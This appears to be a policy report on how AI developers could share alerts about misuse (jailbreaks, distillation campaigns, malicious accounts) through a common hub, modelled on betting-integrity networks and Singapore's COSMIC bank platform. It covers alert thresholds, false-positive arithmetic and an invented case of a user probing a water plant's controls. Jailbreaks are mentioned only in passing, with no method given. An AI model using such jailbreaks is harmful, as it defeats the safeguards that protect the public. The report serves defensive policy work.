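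Choosing a university institute is a serious attempt to deal with conflicts of interest. K&L Gates explains that the institute is one of a class of federally funded research centres that must stay free of such conflicts and generally may not compete with private companies. A developer can therefore give it sensitive information with less fear of helping a rival. However, these centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency, in this case the Department of War. A military that uses software flaws in its own operations may not want every one fixed quickly. When K&L Gates wrote in late July, the government had not explained how it would set priorities or what confidentiality would apply to submissions. The institute's independence is valuable, but companies also need those answers. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the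 project's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share.

Even if it works well, GOLD EAGLE is not a hub for misuse alerts. A developer that uses its model to find a bug in a hospital's software can report the bug to GOLD EAGLE. But GOLD EAGLE does not replace incident reporting, so if a customer is attacking the hospital, the developer has to use other channels.

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI-ISAC | GOLD EAGLE |
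|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Sharing under an agreement signed in March 2025 | Planned, with no known launch | Open since July 2026 |
| Who pays | Member companies | Not announced | US government |
| Who sees the data | Member companies | AI companies and government, under the plan | Federal agencies, the university institute and the makers of the flawed software |
| Who could suppress an alert | The developer that holds the information | Not announced | The agencies that choose which reports to send on |
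| Who or what is left out | Developers that are not members | Not announced | Suspicious accounts and most other misuse |

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre that would combine what government and industry each know about threats, giving government a larger part in sharing information about misuse. Hersman argues that channels built for cyberattacks will not suit the next dangerous capability, which may well be in biology. Companies and government have ways to share what they know about cyberattacks, which are common. Attempts to build biological weapons are rare, intelligence about them is highly classified, and government and industry have no established channel for sharing it. Other policy institutes have made similar proposals, including one for a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks.

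Unlike a rival, a fusion centre could offer developers intelligence about who is trying to obtain a weapon. In terms of the four questions, it would be at least partly a public body, since officials control classified information and would decide how much developers hear. The greater difficulty is what officials might do with information from developers. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take offline its Mythos model and Fable, the version with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said that the trigger had been a narrow jailbreak. It restored both models at the end of the month after reaching an agreement with the government. Forum members send one another jailbreaks, and a developer that has seen one lead to a shutdown may hesitate to tell an official about the next. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and sees this as a reason to build the channel before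 another crisis. Low trust is also a reason to keep the staff who receive alerts separate from the officials who can restrict a model.

Responsibility within the US government became less clear in the autumn. In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. At its first meeting, the group asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to set up ways of reporting incidents, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. CISA, which was helping to plan the AI-ISAC, had no visible place in the new group. Experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA's absence could hamper work with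 infrastructure operators. Developers cannot yet know which part of the government will run a future hub, which is a practical reason to keep the Forum's channel going in the meantime.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. They modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026). The body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying auditors. It would not pass alerts between companies, but its standards could define what hub members must do. The companies first wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The comparison with FINRA is weaker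 without that oversight, because a federal agency supervises FINRA and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it.

### Developers outside the hub

The Forum's membership rules help explain why it is small. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish how it manages their risks, and have a safety process that can delay a release. It must also commit to helping fund the Forum for at least three years. A developer several months behind the leaders could still qualify, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. For many smaller developers, money and staff would be bigger obstacles than capability.

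Smaller developers matter because people banned by large ones can move to them. But every new member is another place from which a jailbreak or a customer's details can leak. If each member independently had a 2% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 11% with six members and 55% with 40. A hub could reduce this risk by sending small developers only the alerts that concern them, and by giving them repaired safeguards or test results instead of working jailbreaks. It could also charge fees according to revenue. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but it will start with other frontier companies, according to its *Progress Update*.

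SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, is not on the Forum's list either. It has far more money than most small developers, so cost is unlikely to be the reason, and a voluntary hub can do little if such a company prefers not to join. According to Li Jia's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move to set up an AI safety organisation* (2026), the standards authority's first round of assessments will probably not include Meta, a Forum member in June, or many developers of open models. Li also reports fears that the authority could become a barrier to entry for competitors. In July 2026, more than 30 companies joined an Open Secure AI Alliance led by the chip maker Nvidia, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Uko, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

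Sports betting can work with several rival monitors partly because they can all send alerts to the same body, such as FIFA for an international football match. AI has no equivalent body. If one group of developers forms around the Forum and another around Nvidia's alliance, an attacker who moves between them may escape detection by both unless the two hubs agree to forward alerts to each other.

Chinese developers present a harder problem. Some might meet the Forum's test for capability, but Anthropic has accused seven of them of distillation campaigns, and a hub can't usefully send DeepSeek an alert about accounts that DeepSeek controls. Betting hubs avoid most of this problem because their usual suspects are bettors and players. American developers are also unsure what export control law lets them share, and Meserole has asked for guidance. A separate channel would still make sense for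 dangers to both countries, such as a group trying to make a virus more transmissible. It could carry warnings about methods but leave out customer data and anything that would help to copy a model.

No membership rule can fully cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the files are on a user's own computer, the developer can't see the requests or close an account. The betting equivalent would be a fixer setting up a private bookmaker that always pays out. Meserole points out that distillation makes this worse when a company openly releases the copied model. If a user rents computing power, the cloud provider still knows who is paying, even if it doesn't read the requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing, so the Forum could ask them to check alerts against their cloud customers as well as the users of their own models. For a model running on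 private hardware, the first signal will usually have to come from a victim or from another company whose service the attacker used, such as a bank or an email provider.

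## Setting the threshold for an alert

Members of the hub have to agree on how strong a signal must be before they pass it on. If the threshold is low, they spend their time investigating innocent customers, but if it is high, their warnings come late or not at all. Betting bodies use more than one threshold for this reason. Operators ask one another about unusual bets quite readily, but they want more evidence before they tell a sports body that a match looks fixed.

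### How betting bodies define an alert

The operators' association, then called ESSA, classed a betting pattern as "unusual or suspicious" if it was unexpected, involved bets of atypical size or volume, and continued after operators had significantly changed the odds to deter it, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2015). Legal Sports Report's *International Sports Betting Integrity Body Reports 72 Suspicious Cases In Q3* (2017) uses the same wording.

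The condition about price is the most informative part. Suppose an operator offers odds of 5.0 on an underdog, and a shrewd bettor thinks the underdog has a 25% chance. A €1,000 bet then has an expected profit of €250. If the operator cuts the odds to 3.0, the same bet has an expected loss of €250, so the bettor stops. A fixer who is 90% sure of the result still expects to make €1,700 and would keep betting until the odds fell to about 1.11. Heavy betting at poor odds therefore suggests that somebody has information the odds don't reflect. That information could be that the match is fixed, but it could also be that the favourite is injured.

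ESSA confirmed a pattern as suspicious only after asking all its members about it, to rule out legitimate reasons such as an operator having set the wrong price. About one in four of the alerts that members raised in the third quarter of 2015 passed this stage.

Some regulators define two grades of abnormal betting but draw the line between them in different places. *Sport and event betting integrity*, the standards of Ontario's gambling regulator (AGCO), defines unusual betting as a pattern that deviates from what an operator or monitor would reasonably expect. It becomes suspicious if nobody can explain it and it points to match-fixing, misuse of inside information or other illicit activity. The Malta Gaming Authority's *Guidance Paper on the Suspicious Betting Reporting Requirements* (2024) calls the lower grade "irregular" and treats it as suspicious if public information doesn't explain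 it, without also requiring signs of illicit activity. Malta will therefore receive some reports of betting that has an innocent but private explanation, such as an injury that a player has kept quiet.

The grade also determines who is told about the bets. In Ontario, the monitor must send reports of unusual betting to all its member operators, which must say whether they have seen similar activity. If the betting is graded suspicious, the monitor must also tell the sport's governing body and other monitors. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Unusual and Suspicious Wagering Activity* likewise requires monitors to send every report of unusual activity to all members.

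### Why Malta refuses to set a number

No stake size or price change automatically triggers a report in Malta. The regulator considers a fixed definition of suspicious betting unfeasible and "somewhat dangerous", because fixers change their methods and a strict definition could exclude new ones. Its guidance instead lists what a report must contain, which suggests which indicators matter to it. An operator must describe the markets affected, when the bets came in, where the account holders are from, whether the accounts are new, and any possible links to participants in the event. The accompanying betting data should cover linked accounts, network addresses, and how the bets differ from both the customer's past behaviour and the rest of the market.

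Operators have found this approach vague. In the Malta Gaming Authority's *Consultation Feedback* (2020), the respondents who commented on the definitions thought the difference between irregular and suspicious betting could be ambiguous. Another respondent wanted monetary thresholds for the regulator's data requests, to reduce unnecessary information. Walsh (2026) reports in *MGA Review* that licensees were still asking for clearer guidance six years later. The regulator still preferred an open approach because it thought rigid thresholds could discourage operators from reporting cases worth examining.

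The regulator has a point, and fixers could also use a published number to work out how much they can stake safely. But without any number, two operators may treat the same bets differently, and a hub can't tell whether a member that reports little has few suspicious customers or just a high threshold. AI developers could avoid most of these problems by publishing their definitions and agreeing the numerical triggers privately. They could also let a reviewer send a signal that falls below the trigger if the reviewer gives a written reason.

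### Colour codes

The state lotteries' network, formerly the Global Lottery Monitoring System (GLMS), grades its alerts green, yellow or red. Most are green, which means the change in odds has a reasonable justification, according to GLMS (2021). Yellow means medium risk and red means high risk (Focus Gaming News, *GLMS reports slight rise in suspicious betting reports in 2021*). *GLMS betting alerts decline in Q2 but football cases rise* (SBC News, 2022) gives the grounds for a red alert.

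The Group of Copenhagen, a network of national platforms set up around the Council of Europe's match-fixing treaty, has a four-colour scale. The table follows the version in the group's *Handbook on Alert and Surveillance system* (2017).

| Colour | Lotteries' network | Group of Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The odds moved for a reasonable cause | Nothing points to a fix; platforms send this only to close a higher alert |
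| Yellow | Medium risk | Odd betting or unverified rumours; goes to selected partners |
| Orange | Not used | A fix is probable but unproven; goes to a wide range of partners at home and abroad |
| Red | Suspicious odds changes, information from members, rumours from a named source, or volumes on the Betfair exchange | Clear proof that a fix is imminent or has just happened; goes to the relevant authority and international partners |

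A red alert from the lotteries can be based on a rumour, while one from a national platform requires proof. Anyone who combined the two feeds by colour would badly misjudge some matches. The same could happen in AI if one developer used "high severity" to mean serious potential harm and another used it to mean strong evidence. Developers should rate the potential harm and the strength of the evidence separately.

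The Group of Copenhagen's alert form has separate grades for how reliable the source has been in the past and how the source knows the information. The two can differ, as when a usually reliable informant passes on hearsay or a stranger reports something they saw. The handbook also calls for a more credible source when fewer sources support an alert. The equivalent in a developer's alert would be to state how often the classifier has been right before and whether a person has read the conversations.

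### Innocent explanations

The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) records and follows up every alert it receives, but warns that an alert on its own is not evidence of match-fixing. ITIA (2026) lists several other reasons for unusual betting: wrongly set odds, well-informed bettors, a player's fitness, fatigue or form, playing conditions, and personal circumstances. Such reasons are common. Of the 1,113 alerts that the lotteries' network issued in 2020, team news prompted 402 and wrong opening prices prompted another 140, almost half in total, according to Focus Gaming News' *GLMS* (2021).

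A hub for AI developers could draw up its own list of explanations that would clear a customer. Besides security teachers, crime novelists and victims of API-key theft, the list might cover customers whose faulty program keeps retrying the same request, and companies whose usage has suddenly changed because they launched a new product. The sender of an alert could record which explanations it has checked, so that recipients don't repeat the work. The sender still won't be able to check some of them, because only the customer knows the answer and asking could warn a real attacker.

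### Price movements and customer accounts

A monitor that sees only odds has to base its threshold on changes in those odds. For example, a fall from 5.0 to 3.0 without any news deserves attention because it raises the implied chance of winning from 20% to 33%. However, news about a team can easily trigger this kind of threshold, and the threshold misses a fixer whose bets are too small to move the odds.

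An operator can also set thresholds on its customers' behaviour. Walsh reports that common warning signs among Maltese licensees include clusters of bets on one market within a short time, unusual stakes, and accounts that share personal or technical identifiers. These signs can reveal a small fix in a busy market, but they also produce false alarms, since housemates share a network address and fans sometimes bet far more than usual on a final. Outsiders can't apply these thresholds because, according to IBIA, only it and its members have the detailed account data its network uses.

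Malta's reporting form allows for both kinds of threshold, since an operator can report a suspicious event, a suspicious account or both.

AI has no public equivalent of betting odds, so nobody outside a developer can monitor its service the way an odds monitor watches a betting market. But the developer can set alert thresholds for groups of accounts as well as single accounts, and it needs to do so to catch distillation campaigns.

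ESSA's condition about price carries over surprisingly well, because it tests how people react when an operator makes the activity less attractive. An AI developer can do this by refusing a request or slowing an account down. Most curious users will probably give up or rephrase the question once or twice. The operator of the virologists' platform came back even after a ban. Such persistence is better evidence than the original request. It isn't conclusive, since security researchers and annoyed customers keep trying too, but it is a good reason to move a signal up a grade.

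### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if real cases are rare enough. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

Developer A has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, so the base rate is one in 100,000. Its detector has a recall of 99%, so it flags 990 of the malicious accounts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 innocent accounts, which is about 100,000. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 990 ÷ (990 + 100,000), or about 1%.

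Developer A then asks Developer B to check the flagged accounts. Assume for now that B has all the same customers and that its detector's errors are independent of A's. B's detector is weaker, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 60% of the 990 malicious accounts, or 594, and 1% of the 100,000 innocent ones, or 1,000. Precision rises to 594 ÷ 1,594, or about 37%.

| | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
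|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by A | 990 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| Flagged by A and confirmed by B | 594 | About 1,000 | About 37% |

Although B's detector is worse than A's in both respects, an alert it confirms is almost 40 times as likely to be right as one from A alone. At ten minutes per account, reviewing everything A flagged would keep about nine people busy for a year, while reviewing only the confirmed accounts would take one person seven or eight weeks.

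However, B fails to confirm 396 of the malicious accounts that A caught. If A drops every case that B doesn't confirm, it catches 59% of malicious accounts instead of 99%. Nearly two-thirds of the confirmed accounts are still innocent, so even agreement between two detectors would be a poor reason to ban someone automatically.

### When a second developer adds little

The jump from 1% to 37% depends heavily on B's mistakes being independent of A's, and they probably won't be. For example, a security teacher who uses both companies' models will ask both about malware. If the two developers trained their classifiers on similar examples, both classifiers are likely to flag the teacher.

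The key factor is the share of A's false alarms that B also flags. The next table varies only this share and keeps B's recall at 60%.

| Share of A's false alarms that B also flags | Innocent accounts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 11% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 3% |
| 60% | 60,000 | 1% |

At 60%, B confirms innocent and malicious accounts equally often, so A learns nothing from B's answer. B's overall false-alarm rate could still be 1% in every row, because 1% of 100 million customers is a million people, and the innocent accounts that A also flagged would be a small part of them. Two developers therefore can't tell from published error rates how much weight to give their agreement. They would have to sample accounts that A flagged and later cleared, and count how many B had also flagged. It also helps if the developers use different kinds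 of evidence. If A relies on what a user wrote and B relies on payment records, the same harmless question is less likely to mislead both.

Two developers can also agree only because one alerted the other. For example, A warns B about an account, B watches it more closely and flags it, and A then counts B's flag as corroboration. Every alert should therefore include where the suspicion began and whether the sender had already heard about the account from someone else. A related problem occurs in betting, where Walsh reports that several Maltese licensees opened an internal investigation only when an outside monitor alerted them. Such firms can corroborate an alert but will rarely start one, and if every member waited for the others, the hub would have no alerts to send.

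The other assumption was that B has all of A's customers. If B has only 30% of the malicious customers and 30% of the innocent ones, it can check 297 of the 990 malicious accounts that A flagged, and has no information on the other 693. It will confirm 178 of the 297, and will also wrongly confirm about 300 innocent accounts. Precision stays at 37%, but the two developers together confirm only 18% of all malicious accounts.

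Betting operators can interpret a report of "nothing found" more easily, because they match on the game and not on the customer. An AI hub would need three different replies: the account holder isn't our customer, they are and we found nothing, or they are and we saw something similar. Only the second should count in the user's favour. For the same reason, Malta's rule that licensees must reply even when they find nothing is a better model than the Group of Copenhagen's "no-answer policy", under which partners reply only if they have something to contribute. That policy saves a lot of email, but when the alert is about an account, silence could mean, for example, that the account holder isn't a customer or that the developer looked and found nothing.

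### Three thresholds for AI developers

How sure a developer needs to be that a user is malicious depends on the step it is considering. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, L the harm the step prevents if they are, and C the harm it does if they are not. The step is worth taking if pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose stopping a scammer prevents 200 units of harm and asking another developer an unnecessary question causes 1. Asking makes sense if the probability that the user is a scammer is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. If wrongly closing an account causes 100 units of harm, closing it makes sense only above 100 in 300, or about 33%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the example shows why different steps need different thresholds. The table is a proposal based on the betting grades, and the time limits are only starting points.

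| | Question | Formal alert | Action against a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A signal that a trained reviewer can't explain from the developer's own records | Checks for innocent explanations, plus corroboration or strong direct evidence | Evidence in the acting developer's own records |
| Who hears | Developers likely to have relevant data | Every member that may face the same actor or method | The user, unless this would harm an investigation, and the hub |
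| What it allows | Searching records and replying | Investigating and watching more closely | Restricting or closing the account |
| When it lapses | After 14 days without support | After 90 days without new evidence | When an appeal or review clears the user |

A question needs a reviewer because, by the arithmetic above, if A sent B every account its detector flagged, it would give a rival the details of about 100,000 innocent customers. Questions about methods can have a lower threshold, since asking whether anyone has seen a certain jailbreak needn't identify a customer.

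A formal alert shouldn't always require corroboration. A developer with complete records of an attack on a hospital already has enough evidence, and other developers may be unable to corroborate it because the attacker has no account with them. The hub can apply its own threshold before passing the alert on. Similarly, the Malta Gaming Authority filtered alerts by risk in 2025 before sharing them with licensees.

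Action against a user needs the strongest evidence because a mistake would harm the user. Ontario lets operators suspend betting, cancel bets or withhold customers' money after a report of suspicious activity, but they must act fairly, reasonably and in good faith. It gives no such power after a report of activity that is merely unusual. A sensible rule for AI would go further and bar developers from closing an account only because a rival sent an alert. Steps that are easy to reverse, such as a temporary limit on requests, can have a lower threshold than a ban.

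Expiry matters more for AI than for betting, because an alert about a person can follow them from one company to the next for years. The Group of Copenhagen has a good procedure for ending an alert, in which the sender issues a green notice with a conclusion and the reason. A developer that clears a user should send such a notice to everyone who received the alert. Otherwise the user remains under suspicion at companies that were never told the outcome. Statistics need correcting too, and IBIA's *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026) warns that its alert total may change as investigations finish.

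The thresholds also need review. Members could check a random sample of signals that fell just below them, since reviewing only the alerts would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

### Where to lower the threshold

The Group of Copenhagen recommends lowering the threshold for automatic alerts when an event carries more risk. Its risk factors include low wages, little media attention and earlier cases involving the same team. This works because a higher base rate makes each alert more likely to be correct. If 10,000 of Developer A's accounts came through a proxy network and 100 of them were malicious, A's detector would flag 99 of those 100 and only about 10 innocent accounts, for a precision of 91%. A could lower its threshold for this group until it had ten times as many false alarms, and half of its flags would still be correct.

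The higher rate has to come from confirmed cases, though. A developer that watches users from one country more closely on a hunch will find more misuse there because it looked harder, and may take this as proof that the hunch was right.

Another reason to lower a threshold is that the harm would be grave, such as help with a biological weapon. But the gravest misuse is also the rarest, so a much larger share of the confirmed alerts would be false. If only 10 of the 100 million accounts were malicious, A and B together would confirm about 6 of them along with 1,000 innocent ones, even if A and B made independent mistakes. That is roughly 170 innocent people for every real case, and many of them would be virologists with good reasons to ask.

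When the potential harm is grave, developers should greatly lower the threshold for questions and human review, but lower the threshold for bans much less. Reviewing 170 accounts to find one person who is trying to make a virus more transmissible is clearly worth the effort, but banning all 170 researchers to stop that person is much harder to defend, particularly if the developer could block the dangerous requests and leave the accounts open. Developers should also expect most of these alerts to be wrong and hire enough specialists to check them, since a general reviewer may not be able to tell vaccine research from dangerous work.

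### Noise and late warnings

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing without a clear purpose burdens members with "low-value noise", meaning information that lacks context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Experience in betting suggests this concern is reasonable. New features on the lotteries' platform raised the number of alerts by 49% in 2025, but reports that someone could act on rose by only 30%, according to the World Lottery Association. If 100 alerts had led to 10 such reports the year before (an invented starting point), 149 alerts would now lead to 13. Only about 6% of the 49 extra alerts would have led to a report, compared with 10% of alerts before. Those three extra reports may still be worth having if checking the other 46 alerts takes little work.

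The Forum's definition depends more on how members write their alerts than on how many turn out to be right. A list of 5,000 account names with no explanation is noise, even if every name belongs to a criminal. A member who briefly explains the suspicion and its urgency, and asks for one specific check, has sent a useful alert even if the check finds nothing. False positives are also worth sharing because they show developers which mistakes their detectors have in common.

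A late warning can do more harm than a false one. Malta gives a betting operator up to three days after first noticing irregular betting to check for a false alarm and file a report. That would have been far too slow against the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If the attacks were evenly spaced and the first developer hit took the full three days, about 22 of the companies would have been attacked before it warned the others.

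With fast attacks, it is better to send a question within hours, mark it as provisional and finish the checks afterwards. Some of these questions will need a correction, which members will tolerate if it arrives promptly.

A team that can review 50 signals a day will be tempted to set its detector's threshold to produce about 50. During a large attack, signals increase, and the team would have to raise the threshold to keep up, just when it most needs to catch more. Developers could prevent a wave of scams from delaying a warning about a pathogen by reserving some reviewers for the gravest harms and agreeing in advance which alerts can wait.

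## Handling an alert from first signal to action

Once a signal passes the threshold, somebody has to check it and somebody has to act on it, often within hours. IBIA's *Members Code of Conduct* sets out how betting operators do this, and most of the steps would also work for AI developers. But betting alerts start from a match. For the many AI alerts that start from a person, a system that Singapore's banks use is a better guide.

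### A betting alert on IBIA's platform

Suppose an operator notices at noon that several new accounts have bet heavily on the underdog in that evening's tennis match. Its staff look for an ordinary reason, such as an injury or a mistake in the odds. If they can't find one, they raise an alert on IBIA's platform, and every other member must check its own records and reply.

The alert can name the players but not the customers. If IBIA needs to know how much customers bet or what kind of accounts they used, a member can send those details to IBIA alone, because they are commercially sensitive. Competing members therefore learn that a match looks odd without learning much about one another's business.

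IBIA's Betting Integrity Officer then reviews the replies and decides whether the betting is suspicious. If the officer finds an innocent explanation, the matter normally ends there. Otherwise, IBIA reports the match to the sport, the regulator or another authority, and also requires the members that took the bets to report them immediately. IBIA does not investigate suspects, so the authorities establish whether anyone fixed the match.

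In the meantime, each operator decides what to do about its own bets. Under the code, members should seriously consider suspending betting on the match and consider freezing winnings. IBIA can expel a member that keeps taking bets despite knowing of evidence of corruption, or one that uses an alert to bet with another operator, whether for profit or to cover its own losses. The second rule is necessary because an alert is inside information that an employee could use to bet elsewhere.

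A case can also start outside the membership. IBIA says its partners, such as sports bodies and regulators, now trigger around 40% of cases. An AI hub should likewise accept questions from banks, hospitals and police forces, which may notice an attack before any developer does.

The technology can be simple at first. Until late 2024, IBIA's platform was based on Jira, an ordinary task-tracking program, according to SBC News' *Bluehouse Technology and IBIA launch enhanced anti-corruption toolkit*. The replacement passed an independent security audit. An AI hub would need such an audit from the start if its messages contained working jailbreaks.

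### How long members have to reply

IBIA's code requires members to reply "quickly and in detail" but sets no deadline. Instead, IBIA monitors the speed and quality of replies, shares response rates with all members every quarter, and can suspend or expel a member that repeatedly fails to answer. Every member must also name at least four people who can receive alerts, which is just enough to cover a week around the clock if each is on duty for 42 hours.

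New Jersey law requires a similar procedure. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Sports pool and online sports pool integrity; confidential information* requires operators to report unusual betting to a monitoring provider and to answer the reports it passes on from others, much as in Louisiana. If the monitor concludes the betting is suspicious, it must immediately notify the state regulator, the sport, the other monitors and its member operators. An operator may then suspend betting on its own authority, but it needs the regulator's approval to cancel bets already accepted. The regulator also has remote access to the monitor's system, so it can see reports the monitor decided not to escalate.

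In Mississippi, the first report goes to the regulator, whose executive director decides whether the threat is credible and whether to tell other operators. The Mississippi Administrative Code is unusual in setting time limits in hours.

| | First report | Replies from other operators | Who judges the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIA | Once the member can't explain the betting | "Quickly", with no set limit | IBIA's Betting Integrity Officer |
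| New Jersey | No set limit | Compulsory, with no set limit | The monitoring provider |
| Mississippi | Within 12 hours | Within 12 hours | The regulator's executive director |
| Malta | Compulsory | Within a week | The regulator |

Even in Mississippi, the two limits add up to 24 hours, not counting the director's own time, and most matches would be over by then. An alert that takes this long helps investigators and may stop a payout, but it will rarely arrive in time to stop the betting.

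Malta has the clearest rule for unanswered alerts. According to the Malta Gaming Authority's *Request for Information and Alerting Manual* (2023), the system automatically marks them "Time-Elapsed", and the regulator may take enforcement action. The label distinguishes a missing reply from a search that found nothing.

Slow replies do less damage if the evidence survives. In Mississippi, an operator that sends or receives an alert must keep all relevant information about the bet and the bettor. IBIA's members must be able to produce audit trails for investigators, although the code gives no retention period. IBIA itself deletes personal data it no longer needs, unless the law requires otherwise. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Duties of a certified independent integrity monitor* requires monitors to keep their records for at least five years. AI developers would benefit from copying IBIA's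 arrangement, in which members, rather than the hub, hold most of the evidence, because a break-in at the hub would expose less.

### What Singapore's banks send one another

COSMIC is a platform on which banks in Singapore share information about customers who may be laundering money or financing terrorism or weapons programmes. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it on 1 April 2024 because criminals were spreading transactions over several banks that could not warn each other, a problem also familiar from betting. MAS (2024) described it as the first centralised platform of its kind in the world. Six large banks took part at first, and sharing was voluntary.

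COSMIC has three kinds of message. MAS proposed calling them Request, Provide and Alert (Global Compliance News, 2021), but the draft rules in Rajah & Tann's *MAS Seeks Feedback on Requirements on FI-FI Information Sharing under COSMIC* (2023) renamed the last two.

| Message | When a bank sends it | Who receives it | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer shows several warning signs and the bank needs to know more | A bank that may hold relevant information | Replies with what it knows |
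| Provide (later Disclosure) | The warning signs pass a higher threshold | Banks with a link to the customer's activity | Makes its own assessment of the customer |
| Alert (later Listing) | The higher threshold again, and the bank has also reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship | All participating banks, through a watch list | Checks customers and applicants against the list |

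The conditions in the table come from the 2021 proposal. The useful idea for AI developers is that recipients should respond differently to each type of message. A developer that receives a question should search its records, and one that receives a warning should make its own assessment. If developers sent every message in the same format, a busy recipient might mistake a question for an accusation.

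Provide messages could also create false corroboration. Under the proposal, a bank that received one could send its own to other banks, so the bank that started a warning could eventually get it back and mistake it for independent evidence.

COSMIC has protections for customers. Before listing a customer, a bank must try to discuss its concerns with them unless this is impracticable. It must promptly remove a listing that turns out to be wrong. A bank that receives information about a customer must look at other evidence, such as its own investigations, before it closes the account. Banks must keep records of the messages and assessments for at least five years, so an auditor can check whether they followed these rules.

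Early results are encouraging but vague. Banks have filed additional reports of suspicious transactions and closed "a significant number" of accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is hard to tell whether the closures were a success without knowing how many of those customers were innocent. MAS plans to expand the system within two years and acknowledges the risk of "undue de-risking", which means dropping legitimate customers because they seem risky. Members of Singapore's parliament had a similar worry about a separate law on scam accounts in September 2026, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

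### An invented AI case, hour by hour

Developer A's classifier flags an account whose user claims to be a contractor preparing a safety drill. Over two days, the user has asked how to get into a particular water-treatment plant's control system without its staff noticing, and A's model has refused to help. The reviewer finds nothing in the account's records showing that the plant hired this person. A would call the police at once if anyone seemed to be in immediate danger, but the user still seems to be planning, so A starts by sending a question to the hub.

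| Time | Step | What the sender shares | What the sender withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | A's reviewer reads the conversations and saves them | Nothing | Everything |
| 11:00 | A sends the hub a question | Coded email address and phone number, the method, the dates and the name of the plant | The customer's name and the conversations |
| 11:10 | The hub forwards the question to B and C | The codes, method and dates, with a case number | A's identity and the name of the plant |
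| 14:00 | C replies to the hub | "Not our customer" | All its customer data |
| 15:00 | B replies to the hub | The phone number matches, with dates and a summary of similar requests | The customer's name and the full conversations |
| 17:00 | The hub sends a formal alert to A, B and C | Its conclusion, its reasons and how sure it is | The name of the plant and most of B's summary |
| 18:00 | A and B each contact the police | The account details and conversations that the law allows | Data about unrelated customers |
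| Thursday 18:00 | The police say that the developers may now act | To the hub, each developer's decision | Details of the police investigation |

A produces the codes by running the email address and phone number through a keyed hash, a calculation that turns each one into a fixed string of characters. B and C run their own customers' details through the same hash with the same secret key and look for identical strings. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but a member with the key could hash every possible phone number and compare the results. At a million per second, trying all ten billion ten-digit numbers would take less than three hours. The codes therefore prevent casual snooping but won't stop a determined member, so the members' agreement has to cover that risk.

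Changing a single letter in an email address also produces a different code. B's customer used a different email address, so B would have found nothing if A had sent only the email code. This is why A also sends the phone number and describes the method, in which a user poses as a contractor and asks for the plan one small step at a time.

### Checking that members really search

C replies after three hours that it has no matching account. If it had not replied within four hours, the hub should have recorded "no reply" and telephoned C's second contact. That limit is reasonable for a case this serious. It is much shorter than Mississippi's 12 hours, but searching for two codes takes little time once a developer has the software.

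A prompt reply can still be worthless, because C could answer "not our customer" in five minutes without searching. Judged by response times alone, C would look like a model member. The hub can catch this by arranging test accounts with senior staff at each developer and occasionally sending out a question that contains one of those accounts' codes. A member that fails to find its own test account has either a broken search tool or a careless team, and the hub should help it fix the problem before threatening to expel it.

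### Weighing the match

A matching phone number doesn't prove that A and B are dealing with the same person, since some services rent numbers to strangers who want to open accounts. So the hub's analyst asks B which plant its user mentioned. B hasn't been told which plant A named, and it names the same one. Detectives sometimes keep a detail of a crime secret for the same reason, to check whether someone knows it firsthand or is repeating what they heard.

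The two accounts now almost certainly belong to the same person or group, but that person could still be a security tester the plant hired. A tester might well use both models and mention the same plant to both. The analyst is more worried that, the previous Thursday, B's user asked for a ransom demand addressed to the plant's owner.

Suppose the analyst initially put the chance of a real plot at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If half of real extortionists would ask a model for such a letter but only one innocent tester in 100 would, the request multiplies the odds by 50, to 12.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. These figures are guesses, but to make them the analyst has to consider how often an innocent user would do the same thing.

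Now suppose C reads the formal alert, looks again at a vaguely similar account and also reports a ransom plot. If the analyst treats this report as independent and equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 625 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%, even though C has only repeated what it read. The analyst can often spot this kind of false corroboration because the new reports all arrive after the first alert and use its phrases.

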